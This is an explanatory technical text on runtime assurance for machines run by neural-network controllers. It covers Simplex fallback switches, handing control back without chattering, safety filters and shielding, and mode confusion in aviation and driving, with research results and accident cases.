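The researchers also simulated a car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks, with a fallback that steers to the centre line and stops. The first lap needed many proofs, but the number later settled at around 40 per lap. On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, each new proof took less than a second, and a check without a proof took about 10 milliseconds. Repairs were much slower, and ten simulated laps with them took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone. The researchers therefore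 recommend doing repairs in a simulator before the system goes into use.

Even a one-second proof is too slow for many machines. The fallback can take over at once while the proof runs in the background, and if the proof succeeds, the capable controller can enter that state the next time. The designer also has to choose how large a neighbourhood each proof covers. In one comparison over 7.5 laps, the smallest neighbourhoods led to 2,945 successful extensions and 123 uses of the fallback. Neighbourhoods four times as wide led to 803 extensions, but more of the proofs failed, and the system used the fallback 268 times.

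### Black-Box Simplex

All of these methods need a fallback that somebody can analyse. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. Its fallback can be a neural network, and the network can be wrong. The switch protects the machine by always storing a complete plan that it has already checked.

The plan is a sequence of commands that keeps the machine safe from its present state onwards, including after the last command, which repeats forever. The system needs one such plan at the start. In each cycle it then does the following:

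1. The capable controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a new plan that begins with that command.
3. The switch simulates the new plan, or runs a reachability analysis if the model includes uncertainty.
4. If the new plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check runs out of time, the switch keeps the stored plan.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the switch deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

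Suppose the car from the braking example is 38 metres from the obstacle and the network proposes to hold its speed. The fallback's plan is to hold speed for one cycle, brake to a standstill and stay there. This takes 37.3 metres, so the switch accepts the plan and stores it. One cycle later the obstacle is 34 metres away and the network again proposes to hold speed. The new plan would also need 37.3 metres, so the switch rejects it and continues with the stored one. The next command in that plan is to brake, and the car stops 0.7 metres short of the obstacle.

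The machine stays safe whatever either controller does, because the stored plan is safe at the start, only another safe plan can replace it, and a safe plan is still safe after its first step. This weakens the first premise of the argument for fallbacks, because engineers now have to establish only that one plan is safe from the present state, not that the fallback is safe in general. They still have to trust the switch and its model of the machine.

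A switch that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the safety proof. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the capable controller keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the switch accepts every safe plan.

In the first case study, simulated robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of one another. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the fallback's plan at the eleventh step had two paths that crossed. The switch rejected it, and the previous plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the switch rejected ten plans, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units. When the researchers added uncertainty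 about the robots' positions or movements to the seven-robot case, the reachability computation took about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

The second case study used a detailed simulation of F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The networks' design assumes two aircraft, and the researchers applied them to groups. They compared the networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart:

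| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, both systems were safe, but the aircraft took much larger detours under the networks alone. Black-Box Simplex changed the direct routes only as much as needed to meet the requirement. With seven aircraft, two came within 277 feet of each other under the networks alone. Black-Box Simplex prevented collisions with required distances of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and the researchers switched between these distances by changing just one number.

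The fifteen-aircraft result is better evidence for the logic than for the speed of the software. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one laptop simulated all fifteen in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would need faster code or more processors. Without them, checks would not finish in time, and the aircraft would stay safe but spend much of the flight on stored plans.

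### Two fallbacks on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues moved most of the computation back to design time, but their switch still adapts the region to the robot's situation. Their wheeled robot has to stay within one metre of its path, a limit they chose for parcel deliveries on pavements. The fallback is a conventional steering rule that aims for a point further along the path. They tested 24 settings and kept two. The 1 m/s setting can recover from more states, but the 1.5 m/s setting usually recovers sooner.

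They built the region for each setting in two stages. First they found an ellipsoid of small errors within which the fallback provably converges on the path, however sharply the path bends. Then they divided the other states into cells and used reachability analysis to prove, cell by cell, that the fallback brings the robot into the ellipsoid without letting it stray more than a metre. They split any cell that failed and tried again. The second stage gave a separate region for each narrow range of curvature, and the whole process took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop.

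While the robot runs, the switch estimates a range for the curvature of the path ahead and identifies the states from which each fallback can recover for every curvature in that range. It allows the proposed action if the predicted state is recoverable by either fallback. Otherwise, the fallback that passed the check most recently takes over, and it can hand control to the faster one once that is safe. Over 81,749 cycles on the real robot, the slowest decision took 4.13 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond control period. This is not a proven limit, and the researchers say the timing needs further analysis.

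The switch was tested with a fault that reversed the capable controller's steering. In a simulation with the same equations as the proofs, predicting one cycle ahead was enough. Across four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. Having two fallbacks let the switch wait longer, handing over at an average deviation of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower fallback and 0.39 metres with only the faster one.

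The real robot behaved very differently. Adding up the tests on circular paths with either fallback or both gives these results:

| Prediction | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration, so the real robot kept moving away from the path for longer than the model predicted. Looking further ahead compensated by triggering the fallback earlier. But the researchers found the right distance by trial, so the evidence that the robot is safe comes from the tests, because the proof covers only the simplified equations. All three violations at ten cycles happened with both fallbacks available, when the switch went straight to the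 faster one. Having both fallbacks gave the capable controller more freedom in simulation, but it also used up some of the margin on the real robot.

In the last test, a neural network trained on recordings of human driving followed an urban track, with the switch predicting twelve cycles ahead. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in all three runs and needed about one brief intervention per run. Three interventions are too few to say much about how reliable the switch is at that setting.

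### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees require the machine to start in the recoverable set, and they depend on the accuracy of the model, the sensors and the timing. In the braking example, an error in any one of these can cause a collision. Suppose the switch measures 38.7 metres to the obstacle, just enough to let the network accelerate for one more cycle before the fallback brakes. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s² instead of 6, the car hits the obstacle at 11.8 m/s. If the brakes work but the distance sensor reads one metre too high, the car hits it at 3.5 m/s. If the sensor is right but the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the car hits it at 7 m/s.

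Designers can allow for such errors by calculating with the worst plausible value of each quantity. The guarantee then covers every case within those bounds, but R shrinks and needless handovers increase. Adjusting a sensor can involve a similar trade-off. Jäger and colleagues estimated the path's curvature from a series of points along it. A long series smoothed out noise but could hide a sharp bend and so lead to a missed handover. A short series reacted to noise and triggered needless handovers. Fixed error bounds don't protect against someone who deliberately feeds the switch false readings, as a later section explains.

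Either the computation or the machine's response can be late. Black-Box Simplex tolerates a late check because it has a stored plan ready, but that plan doesn't help if the brakes respond later than the model predicts.

The model also has to include everything else that moves. The braking calculation assumes a stationary obstacle, and Musau and colleagues assumed that an opposing car would keep its speed and direction for the short time their prediction covers. That assumption fails if the opponent brakes hard. Designers could allow for every manoeuvre a nearby car might make, but in dense traffic almost no state would then count as recoverable, and the fallback would rarely let the car move.

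## Handing control back without chattering

After the fallback has braked for the delivery van and the van has left, the car needs a rule for whether the network may drive again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that early Simplex systems disabled the capable controller after an unrecoverable action until someone re-enabled it by hand.

Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition holds. This condition can be a fixed time, a particular state of the machine or an operator's approval. An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the handover ends.

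A permanent fallback makes sense if a handover is a sign that the capable controller is broken. A network that has lost a camera will probably repeat its mistake, and a technician can find out why. Some coding agents follow similar reasoning when they count blocked actions to decide when to involve a person, as a later section explains. But a permanent fallback is impractical for a car if braking for one van leaves it waiting in the street for a technician. It also increases the loss from every false alarm. In the formula N/(N + M) for the switching threshold, N is the loss from a needless handover. N is much larger if that handover ends the trip instead of interrupting it for ten seconds, so the threshold rises and the switch acts only when the danger is greater.

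A return switch avoids this and need not weaken the safety guarantee. The forward switch still checks every action after the network regains control, so returning too early should at worst cause another handover. Phan and colleagues require only that the system never return control in a state where the forward switch could act immediately. They add that a return switch allows a simpler fallback, which no longer has to complete the task.

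### Chattering at a single threshold

The simplest rule for handing control back is to reverse the rule for taking it away. Suppose the fallback takes over when the gap to the car ahead falls below 40 metres, and the network returns when it rises above 40. Ignoring the time a real car needs to change speed, suppose also that the network closes the gap by 0.2 metres in each 0.1-second control cycle and the fallback opens it by the same amount. From 40.1 metres, the network brings the gap down to 39.9, the fallback restores it to 40.1, and the network takes over again. Control switches ten times a second while the gap stays within 10 centimetres of the threshold.

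Sensor noise can cause this chattering even if the real gap is a constant 40 metres, because a reading that varies by half a metre keeps crossing the threshold.

The handovers in this sequence do damage together, even though none is a mistake on its own. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators, interruptions to other components on board and an unpleasantly abrupt ride. Chattering can also undermine the safety proof. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that engineers usually build the model of a machine from tests that don't include such rapid changes of command. The real machine may then respond differently from the model and break a limit that the proof was meant to guarantee.

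### Hysteresis

Hysteresis means using one threshold for handing control to the fallback and another for handing it back. Suppose the fallback still takes over below 40 metres, but the network regains control only above 50. If the gap opens at 2 metres per second, the fallback stays in charge for at least 5 seconds. If the network then closes the gap at the same speed, the gap takes another 5 seconds to shrink to 40 metres. A full cycle now takes at least 10 seconds, compared with a fifth of a second before.

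The forward threshold hasn't moved, so the protection is the same. Performance is worse, because the fallback now drives at gaps between 40 and 50 metres where the network would have been allowed to stay in charge. The return threshold also has to be a gap the fallback will reach. A fallback designed to settle at 45 metres would never give control back.

Phan and colleagues used this kind of rule for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the forward switch acts if the network's command would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 metres. This allows 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of required clearance and a centimetre for the sensors' blind spots. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs five control steps at full speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the forward switch cannot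 act again during the next four steps.

Some systems already have this gap between thresholds. The path-following robot that Jäger and colleagues built in 2026 hands over near the edge of a large recoverable region but returns control only inside a smaller ellipsoid around the path. In a detailed simulation, the researchers added further hysteresis by shrinking the return threshold to 90% and then 80% of its original value. With the switch predicting half a second ahead, the robot's average deviation under the fallback changed by at most 7 centimetres, with no consistent pattern. The researchers think the distance between the two regions may be enough to prevent chattering. That is plausible, but for this test they reported how far the robot strayed, not how often it switched.

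### Dwell time

A designer can also set a minimum time that the fallback must stay in charge, called a dwell time. The idea comes from the theory of switched systems, which is concerned with stability, meaning that the machine settles down after a disturbance. Switching quickly between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each would stabilise it alone. A controller may let the machine swing further out before bringing it back, and if control switches during each outward swing, the swings can add up.

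The calculation uses Lyapunov functions, the energy-like measures from the previous section. Each controller has its own, and a state that counts as low-energy for one may count as high-energy for the other. Suppose a switch can multiply the energy by at most μ, and the energy then decays at a rate λ. After a time τ the energy is at most μe^(−λτ) times what it was before the switch. It has not grown if

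μe^(−λτ) ≤ 1, which means τ ≥ ln μ / λ

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the minimum is ln 4 / 0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. If the system switches every 3 seconds, the energy after ten switches is at most about a third of its starting value. If it switches every 2 seconds, the bound rises to about 48 times the starting energy. The machine may still be stable, but the calculation no longer shows it.

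A dwell time based on the worst case can cancel the learned controller's speed advantage. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, simulated their fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. The slowest recovery within the region they used took 12.45 seconds, and they made that the dwell time for every handover. They then simulated the whole system on a rectangular track with sides of 7.5 and 10 metres. At its top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the fallback travels about 6 metres during one dwell time, so after a handover at a corner it drove most of the next side. The learned controller alone averaged 0.73 metres per second but strayed up to 1.38 metres from the path, beyond the limit of 1 metre. The combined system stayed within 0.71 metres of the path but averaged only 0.49 metres per second, the same as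 the fallback alone.

One suggested improvement is an *average* dwell time, which allows some quick switches as long as the average interval between switches is long enough.

The more basic objection is that the dwell-time theorem assumes both controllers are stable, and the capable one isn't known to be. Suppose the network drives for ten seconds at a time, and energy grows at 0.3 per second while it does. Each turn would multiply the energy by 20, and the two switches in a round trip could multiply it by another 16. The fallback would then need about 11.5 seconds to undo this, rather than 2.8. For a neural network, the growth rate is usually unknown, so the required time can't be calculated.

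Jäger and colleagues dropped the fixed wait in their 2026 system. They argue that once the robot is inside the ellipsoid, switching theory guarantees stability however often the system switches. But their proof that the energy falls there covers the fallback but not the capable controller, so the objection applies to this system too.

The forward switch keeps the machine safe because it acts at the edge of the recoverable set whether or not the network is stable. An unstable network might repeatedly drive the machine to that edge, and the fallback would bring it back each time. Because safety depends on this switch, a designer can impose a dwell time on the fallback but not on the network. If the network had to keep control for a minimum time, the car could run out of room to brake before the fallback took over. A dwell time of 2.8 seconds on the fallback alone still limits the system to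 one round trip every 2.8 seconds, which prevents rapid chattering but doesn't prove stability.

### Retraining the controller before it returns

Hysteresis and dwell times delay the next handover but don't change the behaviour that caused the previous one. Phan and colleagues tried to change that behaviour with their Neural Simplex Architecture, in which the capable controller is a neural network that keeps learning while the fallback is in charge.

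During that time the network runs in "shadow mode", proposing an action at every step while the machine carries out the fallback's action. A simulation works out what the network's action would have done, and a learning algorithm rewards or penalises the network accordingly. The rover's network received a penalty of 20,000 for an action that would trigger the forward switch and a reward of 10,000 for reaching its target. Every other action received a small penalty that depended on the distance to the target.

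One of the return rules also simulates the retrained network for a set number of steps, and returns control only if the forward switch would not act in that time. The outcome depends on what the network has learned, whereas a distance threshold is the same for good and bad networks. Phan and colleagues used the simulation rule for an artificial pancreas and the distance rule for the rover, and found that neither was very sensitive to the exact number of steps or distance.

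The rover made 10,000 trips through a field of 12 obstacles, and the fallback took over in 456 of them. This led to about 71,000 updates to the network. The researchers then tested the network without a fallback from 1,000 starting points:

| Updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
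| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover met. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the network may have partly learned this field's layout.

The artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. No controller can take back delivered insulin, so the fallback turns off the pump. The network's initial training was deliberately insufficient, and the fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

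Bad retraining of a controller while it is in use can reduce performance but not safety, because the fallback and the switch stay the same. The rover's timeouts, for example, rose from 35 to 50 before they fell.

### Returning control as a planning problem

The system has to decide within one control cycle whether to switch to the fallback, but it can take longer to decide whether to switch back, because the fallback is keeping the machine safe. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) describe a system that uses that time to plan ahead. They tested it on a simulated car whose capable controller was a neural network that drove mainly from camera images. The fallback was the simulator's autopilot, which was usually slower.

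The forward switch compares the two controllers by their expected speed minus their likelihood of a collision in the present situation, both estimated from 164 hours of simulated driving. The return switch instead searches through possible futures. It samples how the weather, the traffic and the car's cameras might change over the next three stretches of road, and estimates how each controller would perform. It also subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of earlier switches. Luo and colleagues leave this penalty out of the forward switch because it could delay a necessary handover. They also forbid returns at junctions and roundabouts and during lane changes.

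They compared Dynamic Simplex with a one-way design that never returns control and a two-way design that uses the immediate score in both directions. Each drove every track 30 times. The table gives the median travel time for each track, with the number of failed runs in brackets:

| Track | One-way | Two-way, immediate score | Dynamic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 s (0) | 129 s (2) | 152 s (1) |
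| 2 | none finished (30) | 108 s (0) | 111 s (0) |
| 3 | 565 s (1) | 427 s (1) | 362 s (0) |
| 4 | 146 s (0) | 117 s (0) | 106 s (0) |

Both two-way designs were much faster than the one-way design. On track 2, the autopilot failed every run when it drove alone, and so did the one-way design, which could not switch back from the autopilot. Planning reduced the average number of returns on every track, for example from 4.5 to 2.4 per run on the first. But a difference of three failures to one in 120 runs doesn't show that planning made the car safer.

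The evidence is stronger from runs in which the centre camera failed permanently at a random moment. The immediate-score design failed 33 of 120 runs, and Dynamic Simplex failed 6. On two of the tracks, Dynamic Simplex returned control slightly more often than the immediate-score design, so the benefit must have come partly from better timing, not just from fewer switches.

With 100 simulated futures, each decision took 0.38 seconds on average. That would be too slow for a forward switch in the braking example, where the car has 0.2 seconds, but is acceptable for a return. The main weakness is that the forward switch in these tests relied on a learned estimate of collision risk, with no proof that the fallback could recover. Luo and colleagues say designers can add such a proof for real use.

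### The jolt on return

A well-timed return can still be rough if the capable controller kept running as though it had control. Many controllers add up their past errors and push harder the longer an error lasts. This helps a cruise control hold its speed on a long hill, but a controller that keeps adding up errors while another one is driving can push too hard when it takes over again.

Suppose a cruise control is set to 20 metres per second and commands an acceleration of 0.1 times the current speed error plus 0.02 times the accumulated error. The fallback holds the car at 15 metres per second for 20 seconds. The current error is 5, and the accumulated error reaches 5 × 20 = 100. When control returns, the cruise control commands 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 m/s², although the car was holding a steady speed a moment earlier. The car then overshoots the set speed, because the accumulated error shrinks only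 while the car is going faster than 20 metres per second.

Engineers call a handover without such a jump a *bumpless transfer*. One method is to stop accumulating errors while another controller is in charge, which would remove the extra 2 m/s² in the example but leave the 0.5 m/s². A more complete method resets the accumulated part when control returns, so that the first command equals the fallback's last one. Here the designer would set that part to −0.5 m/s², and the request would start at zero and rise by 0.1 m/s² every second. A neural network that remembers its own past proposals can have a similar problem, so it should receive the actions the machine actually took.

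Forward switches can be rough too. The network in Luo and colleagues' car could drive faster than the autopilot could handle, so their system slows the car before switching. A forward switch based on the recoverable set shouldn't need this step, since it hands over only in states the fallback can manage.

### Safety filters

A safety filter avoids the problem of handing control back because it never removes the capable controller. It checks each proposed action and, if necessary, changes it just enough to keep the machine safe.

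A common design uses a *control barrier function*, a measure h of the remaining safety margin. *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, 2026) gives the standard condition as dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The margin may shrink, but the maximum allowed rate falls to zero as the margin does.

Suppose a position x must stay at or below 10, and the command u is the speed at which x increases. The margin is h = 10 − x, and the simplest choice is α(h) = h. The condition then becomes u ≤ 10 − x, so at x = 9 a requested speed of 3 is reduced to 1, while a requested speed of 0.5 passes unchanged. If the controller keeps requesting 3, x reaches 9.63 after one second and 9.86 after two, but never reaches 10. A Simplex switch would have let the controller run at full speed until the last safe moment and then replaced it with the fallback.

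The filter guarantees safety but not progress. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to determine whether a filtered system is stable or has "spurious equilibria", which are unintended resting points. For example, a robot may head straight for a target behind a pillar. The filter slows the robot as it nears the pillar, and because the controller never commands a turn, the robot can get stuck there permanently.

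### Why filters chatter too

Hobbs and colleagues write that filters of this kind need more computation but eliminate chatter because their output varies smoothly. Later experiments with real machines and noisy sensors contradict the claim about chatter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied filters that plan a safe path several steps ahead but change only the next command as little as possible. Such a filter lets the machine get very close to a limit and then makes a large correction. The controller heads for the limit again, and the cycle repeats. The researchers instead had the filter simulate the controller over several future steps and minimise the total correction across them, so the filter acts earlier and more gently.

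They tested this on a small drone that had to stay within 0.75 metres of its starting point, while its controller tried to follow a path that went out to 1.5 metres. Looking ten steps ahead reduced the drone's oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The table shows averages over five flights of 497 control steps each:

| Steps considered | Rate of change of commands | Largest correction | Steps with a correction |
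|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.30 m | 194 |

When the filter looked ten steps ahead instead of one, the commands changed 80% less, but the filter intervened two and a half times as often. Hysteresis has a similar tradeoff, since it reduces chattering by overruling the capable controller for longer. In a separate simulation, looking ten steps ahead increased computing time by about 60%. The method also needs a controller that the filter can simulate, so it doesn't suit a human pilot.

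A more obvious remedy is to penalise rapid changes in the commands themselves. On the drone, this halved the rate of change to 15.9 but required corrections at 299 steps. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, this filter also altered a fast but harmless movement that the other filters did not change.

Sensor noise is a separate cause of chattering. In the example with u ≤ 10 − x, an error of 0.1 in x changes the permitted command by only 0.1, but other machines amplify the error. Malik simulated a machine whose command sets the rate of change of acceleration, so a standard filter has to calculate the safe commands from position, velocity and acceleration. With that simulation's noise and settings, sensor error alone typically shifted the permitted command by about 2 units in either direction, while the actuator's whole range was only −3.2 to 3.2.

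Malik added up all the changes in the command during each 6.5-second run. The total averaged 2,178 for a standard filter with a small safety margin and 21 for a filter with a built-in memory, which smooths the safety calculation over time. Both filters kept the machine safe in all 50 runs.

Smoothing the sensor readings before they reached a standard filter failed in every run, and the machine ended up 176 metres past the limit on average. The smoothing removed the command from the safety condition, so the filter had no effect. This extreme result is specific to one design, and a more careful design would let the filter influence the command. But the filter would still act on an out-of-date position, so the machine could cross the limit while the smoothed reading looked safe.

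The built-in memory also causes some delay, so Malik's proof allows the machine to go slightly past the limit, by an amount that grows with the smoothing. With a different type of smoothing, the machine stayed safe in only 92% of runs.

### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, such a filter is often called a shield. It replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, during training or afterwards, so the agent can learn without causing damage.

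How training treats a replaced action affects what the agent learns. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on a simulated inverted pendulum. In one, the agent learned from the safe action that replaced its own. In the other, it received a penalty for its own unsafe action, and the fallback then brought the run to a safe end. After a million training steps, they tested both agents without a shield from 1,000 starting points. The agent that had learned from replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, usually within about 15 steps, while the agent that had received penalties never did. The result was the same with two learning algorithms and when the replacements were random safe actions.

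This is probably because the first agent's training data didn't include the consequences of its bad proposals. The data showed only safe actions, as though the agent had chosen them itself. A shield left on would still protect the machine, but it would have to step in constantly. These results come from a single simple task, and other ways of training with a shield may do better.

### Blending

Blending replaces the switch with a gradual transition. If the capable controller proposes u_c and the fallback proposes u_f, the machine carries out

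u = (1 − σ)u_c + σu_f

The weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the machine approaches danger. Because σ changes gradually, the command doesn't jump, and there is no threshold at which control can flip back and forth.

Blending works reasonably well for braking. If the network would hold speed and the fallback would brake at 6 m/s², an equal mixture brakes at 3 m/s². That is sensible, provided that σ reaches 1 while full braking can still stop the car. The fallback therefore has to start influencing the car earlier than it would with a hard switch, which reduces performance. Jäger and colleagues list this loss among the drawbacks of blending, along with the difficulty of proving that a mixture of two controllers is safe.

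Steering shows why that proof is difficult. Suppose the network proposes to swerve 10 degrees left around an obstacle in the middle of the road, and the fallback proposes 10 degrees right. Either swerve would avoid the obstacle, but with σ at one half the commands cancel out and the car drives straight into it. Blending is safe only if every mixture along the way is safe, and here an unsafe direction lies between the two safe ones. A hard switch would have followed one of the swerves and missed the obstacle.

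## Mode confusion: not knowing who is in control

*Mode confusion* is a mismatch between who or what is in control and who or what an operator believes is in control. For example, a driver who believes the network is steering will not steer. A switch can therefore select the right controller at the right moment and still cause a crash if the driver doesn't know that control has changed.

In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) count two states of a machine as different modes only if the machine could behave differently from then on in a way that affects safety. They call any clash between a machine's perceived behaviour and a person's expectations an automation surprise, and they call a surprise that matters for safety a mode confusion. A car radio that changes station by itself causes only an automation surprise, but a car that stops steering by itself causes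 a mode confusion.

Their definition also covers cases where nobody is wrong about who is flying. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The autopilot was in a different descent mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground and 87 people died.

A driver who knows she is steering and turns too late has made a wrong decision, but she isn't confused about the mode. Inattention can cause mode confusion, though either can occur without the other. A driver reading a phone may correctly believe that the network is driving, and one who is watching the road closely may be wrong about who is driving because the manual left something out. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats the resulting errors as a joint breakdown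 of person and machine. They require a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

People who know how a mode works can still fail to notice that it is active. In the early 1990s, twenty airline pilots flew a simulated mission that included an aborted take-off, and 65% of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Some of them could describe the mode correctly afterwards. Only four of the twenty handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those was following the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

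### The step where belief and machine part

Bredereke and Lankenau treat the machine and the operator's mental model of it as two state machines. Each has a set of modes and rules for moving between them, and both receive the same events. The machine does not surprise the operator as long as the two stay in matching modes.

Suppose a car has three modes. In *network* mode, the network steers and controls the speed, and a tap on the accelerator only makes the car go faster. In *fallback* mode, a braking routine slows the car, and a tap on the accelerator cancels the routine and gives the driver full control, including the steering. In *driver* mode, the driver steers and controls the speed. Her mental model includes only the network and driver modes, because nobody told her about the fallback.

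| Step | Event | Actual mode | Mode she believes | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She presses the start button | Network | Network | Drives |
| 2 | A van stops ahead | Fallback | Network | Slows down |
| 3 | The van leaves and she taps the accelerator | Driver | Network | Speeds up |
| 4 | The road bends | Driver | Network | Goes straight on |

The two machines diverge at step 2, but she can't tell, because the network would have slowed for the van as well. At step 3 she takes over the steering without knowing it. She finds out at step 4, when the car leaves its lane.

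The formal test for this uses a *failure*, which is a pair (s, X). Here s is a sequence of events and X is a set of events that may fail to happen after it. The machine cannot surprise its operator if

traces(machine) ⊆ traces(model) and failures(machine) ⊆ failures(model)

where the traces are all the sequences of events that can occur. In other words, the machine does nothing that she thinks impossible and never omits anything that she thinks must happen. In the example, s is the button, the van, the tap and the bend, and X contains "the car steers". This pair is a failure of the machine but not of her model, so the test finds the confusion. The comparison has to use the machine as she perceives it, since a warning tone she can't hear doesn't help her.

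The test runs in one direction only, so her model can be simpler than the machine. If a tap on the accelerator didn't change the steering in either mode, she could drive safely without learning that the fallback exists. Her model can also be vague. If she expects that the car might or might not steer after a tap, neither outcome will surprise her. But she would have to be ready for both every time, and Bredereke and Lankenau warn that tracking several possibilities can quickly exceed what a person can manage.

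They trace mode confusion to four causes, any of which could produce the crash at the bend. The driver may never have learned about the fallback, or may have dismissed it as irrelevant to safety. She may have missed the light that signaled it, or seen the light and forgotten. A better manual would help with only some of these.

### Searching for confusion by computer

Once both sides are state machines, a program can compare them in every situation they can reach, a technique called model checking. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies it to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators.

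A captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off there. Near that height, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode, which also disarmed the altitude limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb with no limit. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet ("Oops, it didn't arm"), and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500. The only sign that the limit could be lost had been a label disappearing from a display.

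Rushby's version uses three true-or-false values. A means that the limit is armed, L means that the autopilot is in the levelling-off mode, and B means that the pilot believes the aircraft will level off. The pilot's belief matches the machine's state when B = (A or L). Setting the limit makes A and B true. Near the target height, A becomes false and L becomes true, so the belief is still correct. When the pilot then changes the rate of climb, L also becomes false but B stays true, so the pilot wrongly expects the aircraft to level off. The program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds.

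Fixing the design took longer than finding the fault. Leveson and Palmer had earlier proposed keeping the limit armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added that repair to the model, the program found a new surprise, because telling the autopilot to hold its present altitude now cancelled the limit. Removing that effect exposed another surprise, in which the aircraft might level off even after the pilot pressed the limit button a second time to cancel the limit. After one more change, the program checked all seven reachable states and found no more surprises.

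This is good evidence that people overlook such faults when they inspect a design by hand. It is weaker evidence about real pilots, because nobody can observe a mental model directly and the method leaves out attention and workload. Rushby also did not know whether the simplified autopilot matched the real one.

The method works for cars too. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for mode changes that a system does not communicate properly to its driver. They found 52 changes that broke at least one of their rules for the interface. In another check, they found 23 changes for which the specification allowed more than one behaviour, and these came from three ambiguities.

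### Interflug 1991: pilot against autopilot

On 11 February 1991 an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow with 109 people on board when the crew had to abandon the landing. They started an automatic go-around, in which the autopilot flies the aircraft up and away from the runway. The pilot thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward.

The column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail. The autopilot was still on, so it tilted the much larger horizontal stabiliser the other way to maintain the climb. According to a summary by France's accident investigation agency, the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents, it moved the stabiliser to 12 degrees nose-up. When the aircraft reached its safety altitude, the force on the column disconnected the autopilot. The pilot now had manual control, but the stabiliser and the engines were both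 forcing the nose up, and the elevators were too weak to hold it down. The aircraft stalled three times, each time diving and pulling out at 2.5 times the force of gravity. The pilot regained control by reducing engine power, and nobody was injured.

In a letter to the aviation regulator about the incident, the US National Transportation Safety Board (1994) wrote that the crew apparently did not realise they were resisting the autopilot. Above 1,500 feet, a push of about 33 pounds on the column would disconnect it. Below that height, in landing or go-around mode, no amount of force would, and under the manual, pilots were not to try to override it. The cockpit also gave little sign that the pilots and autopilot were working against each other. The aircraft made a distinctive sound when a pilot moved the stabiliser by hand, but practically none when the autopilot moved it.

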